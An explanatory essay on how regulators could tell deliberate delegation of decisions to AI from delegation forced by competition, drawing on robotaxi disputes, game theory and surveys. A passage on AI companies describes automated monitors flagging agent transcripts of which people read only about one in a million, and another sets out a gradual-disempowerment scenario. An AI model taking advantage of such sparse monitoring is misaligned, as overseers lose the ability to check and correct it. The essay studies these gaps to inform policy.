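# How law can separate a deliberate choice to delegate decisions to AI from delegation under competitive pressure

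## What does it mean to hand a decision to an AI system deliberately?

Companies, public agencies and armed forces increasingly let automated systems make decisions that people used to make, such as when a car should brake, which benefit claims need checking or whether a shape on a sensor is a target. Some do it because they judge that the system performs better or costs less than a person. Others would rather have kept the decision but fear losing to rivals that have already delegated it. The difference matters to law because a person who made a choice can explain it, answer for it and reverse it, while an organisation that only kept pace with its rivals may have nobody who can do so. No known law makes this distinction by name, but existing and proposed rules contain parts of it, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from organisational economics.

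To a passenger in a driverless taxi, a deliberate choice to delegate the driving to AI can look the same as delegation under competitive pressure. One city's council might take evidence in public, consider requiring a human monitor in every car, and then issue a permit for cars without one, which it can later withdraw. In a neighbouring city, a taxi company might remove its safety drivers, the employees who sit in the car ready to intervene, because a competitor has already removed its own.

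Washington, DC held an inquiry of this kind in 2026. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a July hearing on a bill to allow driverless taxis lasted ten hours and drew testimony from over 80 people and organisations. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that a council committee voted the bill down on 12 November. That vote is at least good evidence that the council was free to refuse.

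Austin, Texas looks more like the neighbouring city, at least in outline. Tesla launched a taxi service there in 2025 with human supervisors in the front seats, and in January 2026 it began to offer rides without them in "a few" of its cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). The trade outlet TTNews described Tesla as lagging behind Waymo, the Alphabet company that has carried passengers without drivers since 2018 and also operates in Austin. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had repeatedly promised unsupervised rides by the end of 2025. Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running unsupervised. These facts don't establish Tesla's motive. It may have acted under pressure because it was behind and had made promises, or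 it may have become satisfied with its software.

### Delegation and decision support

Delegation means giving a system the authority to settle a question without a person deciding each case. A car that picks a route and steers along it has that authority. Delegation differs from decision support, in which a system advises and a person decides, as when a navigation app suggests a route.

Delegation involves more than handing over work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes it from splitting a task into parts because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of failure modes, draws the line at execution. It notes that permission to act directly can change how fast and how far consequences spread,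 and that it removes a chance to review the action beforehand.

Delegation has to be assessed one decision at a time. An agency might let an AI system rank applications but not reject any, and let it schedule the interviews on its own. Someone who knew only that the agency "uses AI" would know almost nothing about which decisions it had delegated.

### Formal and real authority

A person's signature at the end of the process does not show whether the decision was handed to an AI system either. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They attribute the gap between the two to differences in information.

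In their model a boss and a subordinate must choose one project from several, or none. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who knows the facts picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. A boss who does not know them, but whose subordinate does, accepts the subordinate's proposal. That proposal is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. If neither is informed, nothing happens. With g(E) as the cost of the boss's own effort, her expected payoff is:

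E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which the boss rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal, which occur with probability (1 − E)·e. In those cases the subordinate has real authority, although the boss holds all the formal authority. If the subordinate is informed 90% of the time, a boss who is equally well informed has to rely on the subordinate's proposal in 9% of cases. If she is informed only 10% of the time, she has to rely on it in 81% of cases, even though she still has the same right to decide.

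It is rational for the uninformed boss in this model to sign, because overruling the proposal blindly would probably produce something worse. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency, and both are common where software produces recommendations faster than people can read them. In their account, the boss's loss of control also has a benefit, because subordinates put more effort into proposals they expect to stand.

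Aghion and Tirole were writing about human subordinates with careers and private interests. Their argument also applies to software if its recommendations sometimes differ from what a fully informed boss would choose, and a badly specified objective is enough to cause that. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, applies their distinction between formal and real authority to commercial language models. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off on the decisions.

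Park also considers the vendor's role. In experiments with 20 two-option business scenarios, Park compared a version of Meta's Llama model from before alignment training (the stage at which a developer tunes a model towards chosen values) with one from after it. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave legitimate reason to. A company that relies on such a model may therefore be approving priorities that the vendor set. The experiments tested only models, so they do not show how often managers defer to a model's advice.

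*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) gives a usable test for whether a person who signs off on an AI system's recommendation has made the decision. The person must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation in practice. They also need enough time and competence. An official with two minutes per file and no access to the underlying evidence has little more than formal authority, and the system that nominally supports that official's decisions is in practice making them.

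### What makes a delegation deliberate

A delegation is deliberate when someone with authority to refuse it chose it after weighing the alternatives, for reasons that would hold even if rivals did not delegate, and kept a way to take the decision back. These four conditions are a synthesis, and no statute sets them out together. Recent disputes over driverless taxis show what each requires.

A government body can deliberately delegate a decision to an AI system only if it has the authority to refuse. In August 2026, Waymo received the last approval it needed to start service in San Diego (Aere, 2026, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*). The next month, the city council voted unanimously to ask California's leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate (Voice of San Diego, 2026, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*). California's Public Utilities Commission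 had already let Waymo sell rides in San Francisco over city officials' objections, according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*. Any deliberate choice to delegate in these cases was the state's, because the cities could only object.

Handing over a decision deliberately involves weighing alternatives, and there are usually options between a driverless fleet and no fleet. Minneapolis held a public hearing on requiring paid, licensed drivers to monitor driverless taxis (MPR News, *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations*, 2026). The mayor vetoed the resulting ordinance, and the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026). Boston councillors proposed keeping driverless taxis off the streets until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs and set permit rules, and requiring a human operator in each car even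 then (Bloomberg, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025).

Keeping a decision with people can be the better choice even when an AI system outperforms them. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a formal model in which a firm may choose not to delegate to a superior AI because delegating would give its workers less reason to invest in their own judgement.

The Washington bill contained a clause that would have conflicted with this condition. If the transport department missed its deadline on an application, the application would have counted as approved. Rogers defends the clause as a way to encourage prompt decisions, and agencies do sometimes block applications by not acting on them, but it would have allowed permits to be issued without anyone weighing them.

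A city might allow driverless taxis for reasons that would hold even if no other city had them, such as expecting fewer crashes or better transport for people who cannot drive. Commercial reasons are harder to sort, since almost every cost saving also helps a firm against its competitors. It is useful to distinguish a firm that wants the saving for its own sake from one that fears what happens if only its competitors have it. A company that studies Waymo's safety record and concludes that the technology works has a reason based on the technology, even though the evidence came from a competitor. Regulators could probe such motives by asking whether the company would still delegate if its rivals were reliably bound not to.

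*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset those goals later. On that view, an irrevocable delegation gives up control even if the original choice was careful. New York City kept its ability to reverse its decision by limiting its Waymo pilot to eight cars and a fixed period, and it let the pilot lapse on 31 March 2026 (Zipper, 2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*).

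A city can withdraw a permit for driverless cars after a fatal crash, but it cannot undo the crash. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want tighter limits on authority for tasks with irreversible effects. A legal right to withdraw a delegation can also gradually become unusable. A company that has dismissed its drivers and closed its training school may still have the right to return to human driving but no means of doing so.

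The four conditions concern who made the choice and whether anyone can revisit it, not whether it turns out well. A council can hear every witness and still approve a dangerous system, and a company that automates out of fear may end up with safer cars.

### Pressure and drift

Delegation is pressure-driven when an actor would rather no one delegated the decision, but delegates it anyway because others do or may. Payoff tables can express this situation exactly, but real cases tend to be messier, as Uber's self-driving programme illustrates.

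In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that for more than a year before the crash, Uber's cars had failed more often than its competitors' while the company relaxed some safety precautions. Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 9,000 km between human interventions on California roads, while Uber's were struggling to reach 20 km on different roads in Arizona, according to a New York Times investigation relayed by the trade magazine Autofile (2018). Uber's staff nonetheless faced mounting pressure to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. The company had also cut the backup drivers in each car from two to one, which doubled the distance a pair of drivers could log, according to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*.

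This fits the pattern of pressure, with reservations. Uber had reduced human supervision but had not yet handed over the decision, because a driver remained in the seat. Some of the pressure also came from inside the company, from a wish to impress top executives. The definition requires that managers wish the whole industry would slow down, and nothing in these accounts shows that Uber's managers had that wish.

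Drift is delegation that builds up through small changes of practice without anyone deciding on it. The companies that build the most advanced AI are a current example. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, traces how these companies have handed AI agents first the work of AI research and then the checking of that work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues infer from the flagging rate that the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million.

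Probably no one proposed that ratio. It could have arisen because the agents' output multiplied and the number of reviewers did not. Senior people still make major decisions, such as whether to release a model, according to the same report. But the share of research work that AI "leads" at Anthropic rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In such work, the agents carry out most of a task from a general request, while people supervise and approve the results. Whether people are still deciding depends on how much judgment their approval involves, which is Aghion and Tirole's question.

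Pressure and drift often occur together. Pistillo and colleagues attribute much of the handover of decisions to AI to competition, because once most of a process is automated, each remaining human step delays the rest, and a rival may be removing the same step. Pressure and drift still call for different remedies. A rule that requires somebody to make and sign a decision can interrupt drift, because it makes someone examine an arrangement that nobody had examined. The rule does much less when a manager has examined the arrangement and dislikes it, but will sign anyway because a competitor has already done so.

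### Two test cases

An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task under set conditions, such as in a mapped district in tolerable weather. Under those conditions, no person needs to watch the road. Driver-assistance features do not qualify, because they steer or brake while a human stays alert and responsible.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A person still decides to activate it, and usually decides where and for how long it operates, but the system chooses which object or person to strike. A drone whose operator picks every target does not meet this definition, even if it flies itself.

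Both systems can make fast, lethal and irreversible mistakes, and in both fields developers watch their rivals closely. They differ in who can impose a rule on everybody. A state can bind every company on its roads. If it requires a safety driver, no operator there loses passengers to a competitor that saves money by not employing one, and a company's reasons for wanting driverless cars can then be judged on their merits. That power ends at the state's border, and firms can choose where to launch. When Tesla dropped its monitors in Austin, it had not yet applied for the permit required to test without safety drivers in California, according to TTNews.

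No authority can bind every army. A government can restrict its own forces, and a treaty restricts the states that join it, but a defence ministry that would prefer to leave targeting to people must still plan for an adversary that has not agreed to do the same. Even if the ministry has full authority to refuse, studies the alternatives for years and keeps the means to reverse its decision, its reasons will still depend on what its rivals do.

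## How does competition lead people to delegate decisions they would rather keep?

In 1969, after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins took a hockey stick to the head, *Newsweek* reported on why professional players still skated without helmets. Some were vain, many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule from opponents. One player said that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear them. Green's injury so upset another player, Don Awrey, that he vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but he went on playing without one.

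In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) called such cases binary choices with externalities. The choice is binary because a player either wears a helmet or does not. It has an externality because it affects how well other people do or which choice suits them best. An organisation deciding whether to keep a decision with people or delegate it to an AI system can be in the same position as the hockey players.

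### When delegating pays whatever the rival does

Suppose that two banks compete to lend to small businesses. Loan officers at both banks take days to decide each application, and each bank earns a payoff of 3. Either bank could instead let an AI system decide within minutes. The system makes more bad loans than the officers do, which costs the bank that uses it 1. But a bank that answers faster than its rival takes customers worth 2 from it. In the table, the first number in each cell is Bank A's payoff and the second is Bank B's.

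| | B keeps the decision | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the decision** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its loan officers, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 1 by keeping its officers and 2 by delegating. A gets 1 more by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping their officers. Neither wins customers from the other, and both are left with the bad loans.

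Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Schelling's definition, each side has a dominant choice, which is better for it whatever the other does. Each would like the other to choose the opposite, and both would do better if neither made its dominant choice. Even if the two banks' managers agreed that this table describes them and promised to keep their loan officers, each could still delegate, because the promise doesn't change the payoffs.

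The table also shows that a bank's wishes depend on whom a rule would cover. If a rule stopped only B from delegating, A would still delegate, because 4 is more than 3. Yet A would welcome a rule that stopped both banks, as the hockey player would have. A regulator who asked A only about a rule for B could mistake A for a bank that had freely chosen its AI system.

With more than two firms, each one may bear a smaller share of the harm it does. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a model of this for firms that replace workers with AI. Each automated task saves the firm an amount s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. But the worker who lost the job now spends less, which removes an amount ℓ from the sales of the whole industry. With N identical firms, the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of that loss. If automating has no other costs, every firm automates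 everything, and every firm's profit falls as a result, whenever:

ℓ/N < s < ℓ

In a model industry of ten firms, automating a task saves a firm 30 but reduces the industry's total sales by 50. That loss is spread evenly across the ten firms, so the firm that automates loses only 5 in sales and comes out 25 ahead. When all ten firms do the same, each is 20 worse off per task than if none had. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 50, so it would keep the worker. In this model, more competition therefore makes the problem worse.

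The result depends heavily on the numbers used. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, automating a task saves 70% of a wage and reduces the industry's sales by 35% of a wage. At those values, some automation benefits the firms jointly, and the model predicts only that a very crowded industry will automate at twice the rate that would be best for it. The model also concerns replacing workers rather than delegating decisions, and a firm can do either without the other. Only its account of how firms act when the harm falls mostly on rivals applies to delegation.

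Competitors can sometimes benefit from restraint even if not all of them join in. Schelling used k for the smallest number of participants who gain by holding back together even if nobody else does. Those who stay out gain still more, so the members must tolerate free riders. The size of k varies. If enough whaling ships hunt without limit, no number of restrained ships will benefit from their restraint, whereas a few shipowners can profitably share the cost of a lighthouse that everyone uses. Delegation could resemble either case. A few banks might do well by keeping their loan officers if their customers are loyal, but they would not if their customers all go to whichever bank answers first.

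### When trust in the rival is enough

The incentives change if a bank no longer gains by delegating alone. Suppose each bank earns 4 when both keep their loan officers. The AI system's bad loans cost a bank 2, and losing its own customers costs it 3. Customers taken from the rival are worth only 1, because the bank knows nothing about their history.

| | B keeps the decision | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
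| **A keeps the decision** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its loan officers, A now does best by keeping its own, which gives it 4 instead of 3. A delegates only if it expects B to delegate, because delegating then gives it 2 instead of 1. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. The outcome is stable if both banks keep the decision or if both delegate it. A bank may still delegate because it fears its rival will, but no longer because it hopes to get ahead.

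Suppose bank A believes that B will keep its loan officers with probability p. A can then expect a payoff of 1 + 3p from keeping its own and 2 + p from delegating, so keeping them is better if A thinks B is more likely than not to do the same (p above one half). In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 1 + 2p from keeping them and 2 + 2p from delegating. Delegating is better by 1 at every value of p, so no amount of trust in B would make keeping them the better choice.

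The hockey players could have been in either game, depending on why they went without helmets. If a helmet slowed a player down, he would have wanted to take his off even when everyone else wore one. If he mainly feared ridicule, he would have been content to wear one once the others did. Schelling noted that a rule can also change what people infer from a choice. A baseball player doesn't look timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires, though a hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might have looked cowardly. Similarly, a firm that keeps human reviewers after its rivals have dropped them may look backward to investors, but it wouldn't if the law required them.

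Once the players in an assurance game have settled on the worse outcome, talking may not be enough to get them out of it. Schelling described people stuck there with "everyone waiting for the others to switch". Public statements can also weaken trust. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that in February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A rival that believed him would have less reason to expect restraint from anyone, although cutting jobs is not the same as delegating decisions.

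Trust is also harder to sustain when firms cannot observe one another. Schelling pointed out that when weapons are concealed, someone who would go unarmed if others did cannot tell whether the others are armed. Delegation is often concealed too. A bank can find out how quickly its rival answers loan applications, but it cannot easily find out whether a loan officer read them.

Observation also matters in the prisoner's dilemma when the same firms meet repeatedly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) summarises results showing that repeated play can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish defection. With the payoffs in the first table, a bank that breaks an understanding not to delegate gains 1 in the first year. If its rival then delegates for good, the bank gets 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if the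 bank values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. This condition is not demanding, but it assumes that the rival notices the breach within a year.

States face the same two games. Dasdan says that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms build-ups both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, in which a state prefers to show restraint if it expects others to do the same. Dasdan's own example of competitive pressure is the drone war in Ukraine.

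### Decisions too fast for people

In these examples, a bank that kept its loan officers would lose business, but the officers could still do the work. In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, which is too fast for a person.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace this to the design of stock exchanges. Most exchanges accept orders at any instant and process them one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. Traders who had just offered to sell a fund that tracks the same index are now asking too little, so they rush to cancel while others rush to buy at the old price. Even if they all saw the same public information at the same time, the exchange has to process one trader's message first, and that trader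 makes money at another's expense.

Using exchange data timed in milliseconds, Budish and colleagues found that the prices of closely related assets stop moving together over very short intervals, which creates many arbitrage opportunities. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to exploit these opportunities without making them smaller or rarer.

Their study did not establish how much money these races involve across a whole market, because ordinary market data don't record the orders that arrive too late. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used the messages that traders exchange with the London Stock Exchange, which include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Their data covered about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same shares at the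 same price at almost the same moment, and some succeeded while others failed.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The margins were so small that in about 4% of races the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. A person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to a signal, 20,000 times as long as a margin of 10 millionths, so a firm that required someone to approve each order would lose every race.

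Aquilina and colleagues found that races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, and that the six most active firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but the total extrapolated to share markets worldwide was about $5 billion a year. That estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race.

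The payoff tables do not show that speed can rule out human review of individual decisions. A bank under pressure has intermediate options, such as keeping loan officers for the largest applications. A trading firm in these races can have people write the rules, cap the losses and switch the system off, but it has to leave the race if it insists on having someone judge an individual order before it goes out.

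These studies do not show that traders wanted to keep the decisions. Aquilina and colleagues note that the move from trading floors to electronic markets has on the whole lowered the cost of trading, which is a good reason to automate even without a race. Losing the race for speed also did not put every slower firm out of business. Firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that other traders took in races, so being slower cost them money, but they were still trading. The advantage of a few microseconds comes from the exchanges' own rules. Budish and colleagues propose processing orders in batches, for example every tenth of a second, which would make tiny speed differences nearly worthless but would still be too quick for a person to approve each order.

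### Do firms that keep human oversight lose?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could lead people to permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system seizes power. On this account, these institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human work and judgement, and that need would fade as AI became the more competitive option.

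Kulveit and colleagues argue that once AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, firms that give them substantial control will gain an advantage. Firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Investors will then favour the firms that rely on AI, because those firms can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. In their account, decision-makers who give in to these pressures eventually displace those who resist.

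Kulveit and colleagues add that expecting automation can do damage before automation arrives. A bank that expects to automate lending in five years has little reason to train junior loan officers now, and a graduate has little reason to become one. They call this anticipatory disinvestment. It leaves fewer people able to do the work, which makes automation more attractive and confirms the original expectation.

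This could also hide the pressure that caused the delegation. Suppose that, after some years without training, the banks in the first table each get 1.5 instead of 3 when both keep the decision. They would now be better off both delegating, which still gives each of them 2. A manager who tells a regulator that the AI system outperforms the bank's loan officers would be telling the truth, even though the bank originally delegated because it feared its rival.

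The evidence is much better for some steps of this argument than for others. Firms are certainly adopting AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among these large American companies has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, rising faster in the technology sector than elsewhere. But a firm that adopts AI may use it only for advice.

The claim that firms lose by holding back has less support. Among companies that had integrated AI deeply, the same study found that profitability followed a J-curve, worsening before it improved. It found little effect on productivity. A company that waited might therefore have done better for a while. These figures do not yet show the displacement that Kulveit and colleagues predict, but they don't refute the prediction, which is about more capable systems with more authority.

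Some evidence suggests that competition weakens oversight inside companies that develop AI. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to shorter governance timelines. It argues that ethics teams can lose influence even in companies sincerely committed to ethics, particularly if the teams have no authority over operations. A comparison of cases cannot establish that competition was the cause, but the finding fits the Apollo Research report's account of AI companies where each remaining human step delays the rest of an automated process.

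Oversight may also become more expensive as AI improves. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Bastani and Cachon (2025) showing that as AI grows more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to oversee it well. A reviewer who finds one error in 10,000 cases has little reason to read the next case carefully, and an employer would have to pay a lot to change that. If so, firms could abandon oversight to save money even without pressure from rivals, and competition would lead them to do it sooner.

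Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. This position paper applies research on automation and human-computer interaction to AI agents, so it gives good grounds for concern but does not measure how fast bank staff or military operators would lose their skills. Evidence that organizations are investing less in people is weaker. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to early signs that AI is hurting entry-level workers most. This could be because firms that expect to automate are hiring fewer juniors, but firms whose AI systems already do juniors' work would also hire fewer.

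The shift may also be hard to see because people would still be present. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people working alone will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous systems. If such teams win business while their human members stop shaping the results, the work could move away from human values with a person still nominally in charge. This is a conjecture, but it shows how a firm could lose what Aghion and Tirole call real authority while keeping formal authority.

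### Would anyone stop it?

The last step, in which delegation spreads and nobody stops it, is the most disputed. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios like this one treat technology as the driving force and society as passive, and that they include feedback that reinforces the trend but none that slows it. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI as it threatens their jobs and autonomy, and the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, whose institutions and laws already differ.

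People have resisted automation before. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. A strike against a whole industry could matter more than one firm's restraint, because it makes the same demand of all the competitors at once. The council committee in Washington, DC that voted down driverless taxis also interrupted a trend that companies were pushing.

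Kulveit and colleagues anticipate some of this. They expect states to try to protect people's economic role, and companies to use their growing wealth to turn policy and public opinion against these efforts. The disagreement is over which side would be stronger, and each view has some historical support. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted it. He also doesn't test whether firms that keep human oversight lose business, so his critique is more about whether societies would tolerate the process than about whether the competitive pressure exists.

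Jedlička's point that beliefs can be self-fulfilling also applies to delegation. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In an assurance game, every firm would keep the decision if it expected the others to, but a widespread belief that rivals will delegate could be enough to make them all delegate. A forecast of widespread delegation could also alarm people into demanding a rule that prevents it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the firms would delegate with or without the forecast, so it could change the outcome only by helping to bring about such a rule.

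## How could a regulator tell a chosen delegation from a forced one?

The two banks in the prisoner's dilemma both delegated their lending decisions and ended up worse off. Banks that benefit from delegating can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose each bank earns 2 while both keep their loan officers, but the AI system now makes better loans than the officers do, which adds 1 to the earnings of any bank that uses it. The system is also faster, so a bank that delegates alone takes customers worth another 1 from its rival.

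| | B keeps the decision | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the decision** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

A does better by delegating whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 2 if B keeps its officers, and 3 instead of 1 if B delegates. So both delegate, as before, but now each gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if neither did.

A regulator would struggle to tell the two industries apart from outside. In both, every bank replaces its loan officers with AI, a bank that delegates alone earns 4, and a bank that holds out alone earns 1. Seeing a hold-out lose customers therefore doesn't show which industry it is in. The industries differ only in the banks' profits when they all act alike. When all the banks move from loan officers to AI, each bank's profit falls from 3 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and rises from 2 to 3 in the other industry.

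Comparing a lender's profits before and after it delegates decisions to AI doesn't reliably show whether the delegation was forced, because profits also change with interest rates, loan defaults and the cost of installing the software. Profitability at some large American firms worsened and then improved after they integrated AI deeply, so by this measure their delegation would have looked forced at first and chosen a few years later.

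### What people use and what they want

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. It implies that Schelling's hockey players, who played without helmets, valued winning above safety. But according to a Taipei Times column on Schelling's work, the same players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret votes, so the rules people support may reveal more than their individual choices. The column gives no figures for the votes, but economists have measured a similar gap elsewhere.

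*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. Users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so they seemed to value both platforms highly. The researchers then offered an arrangement in which all participating students at a university would leave together. Users were willing to pay for this, an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram. When asked why they still used the platforms, they most often cited a fear of missing out.

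Dislike of technology companies might have explained the students' answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps. Users valued those even when asked about everyone giving them up. TikTok resembles the prisoner's dilemma, and maps resemble the case in which both banks gain. Download counts alone would not have distinguished the two cases, because the apps were popular in both.

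### The counterfactual test and the common rule

In the counterfactual test, a regulator asks whether an actor would still delegate if a reliable rule stopped its rivals from delegating. As the prisoner's dilemma showed, the answer can be misleading unless the regulator also asks whether the actor would welcome a rule that stopped everyone, including the actor.

| | Would a bank delegate if only its rival could not? | Would it welcome a rule that stopped both? |
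|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Yes: 4 instead of 3 | Yes: 3 instead of 2 |
| **Assurance game** | No: 3 instead of 4 | Yes: 4 instead of 2 |
| **Both banks gain** | Yes: 4 instead of 2 | No: 2 instead of 3 |

A bank that would stop delegating if its rival had to stop is under pressure. A bank that would carry on may think well of the system, or it may just want its rival's customers. People sometimes want to continue even if others stop, yet would prefer that everyone stop. Students who used TikTok wanted an average of $40 to leave the platform in one study, even if the other participating students left, yet they would have paid for everyone to leave.

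Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, put versions of both questions to parents of teenagers. In their main experiment, 993 American parents stated how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's education, worth $60, if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The researchers designed the payments so that parents did best by stating their true value. They drew a sum of money at random, and a parent whose stated value exceeded that sum got the subscription, while any other parent got the money. A parent who valued the subscription at $25 but claimed $40 could therefore get it instead of $35 in cash.

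Parents offered over 60% more for an AI subscription when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did. Yet 44% of them said they would prefer a world in which no student could use AI. That share was 57% among parents who had also read about an experiment in which students' scores fell by nearly 20% once they lost access to AI, but these parents offered about as much for the subscription as the others did. The answers about a world without AI are weaker evidence than the offers because no money depended on them.

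In follow-up experiments, parents who heard that more teenagers used AI did not think better of its quality. They were apparently responding to pressure rather than taking other families' choices as evidence that AI works. A regulator could similarly check a company's files to see whether a rival's launch changed the company's estimate of how well the system works, or only its own launch date.

It is unclear whether companies behave like these parents. Chicago Booth's *Parents trapped between circuits* reports the researchers' suggestion that companies may overinvest in AI to avoid falling behind, but their experiments included no companies. A regulator also can't easily pay a bank to be honest about its AI system. It could instead look at places where a rule already stops every competitor from delegating. If a taxi company runs driverless cars in one city but asks another city to keep its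 rule requiring safety drivers, that is fairly good evidence that the company delegates under pressure.

### Secret ballots and reasons to lie

A company may hesitate to say publicly that it would welcome a rule against its own product, since investors could take this as an admission that it is behind. It might be more candid if the regulator held a secret ballot among all the competitors on a rule that would apply to all of them.

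A survey of American security practitioners resembles such a ballot, but it covers only one side. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) collected confidential answers from 111 people, 87% of whom had served or were serving in the US government. They found that 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, while 10% were opposed, and that 56% would rule out lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Many of the same people worried that adversaries' AI would erode American technological superiority, so they may support a common rule but still want the United States to keep up if there isn't one.

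The survey has some limits as a measure of support for a rule. The researchers recruited experts rather than drawing a random sample, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, supported the work. No Chinese or Russian officials took part. Respondents also had less confidence in international coordination than in any other safeguard the survey covered, and some doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. Respondents who expected a rule to fail could support it without expecting it to constrain them.

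A secret ballot spares voters embarrassment, but they can still be dishonest. Suppose bank B already has a good AI system and bank A won't have one for two years. Until then, A earns 1 and B earns 4. A ban on both banks would raise A's earnings to 2, so A votes for it and tells the regulator that competition is forcing everyone to delegate. Once A has its own system, both banks would earn 3 by delegating, so A starts to lobby for repeal.

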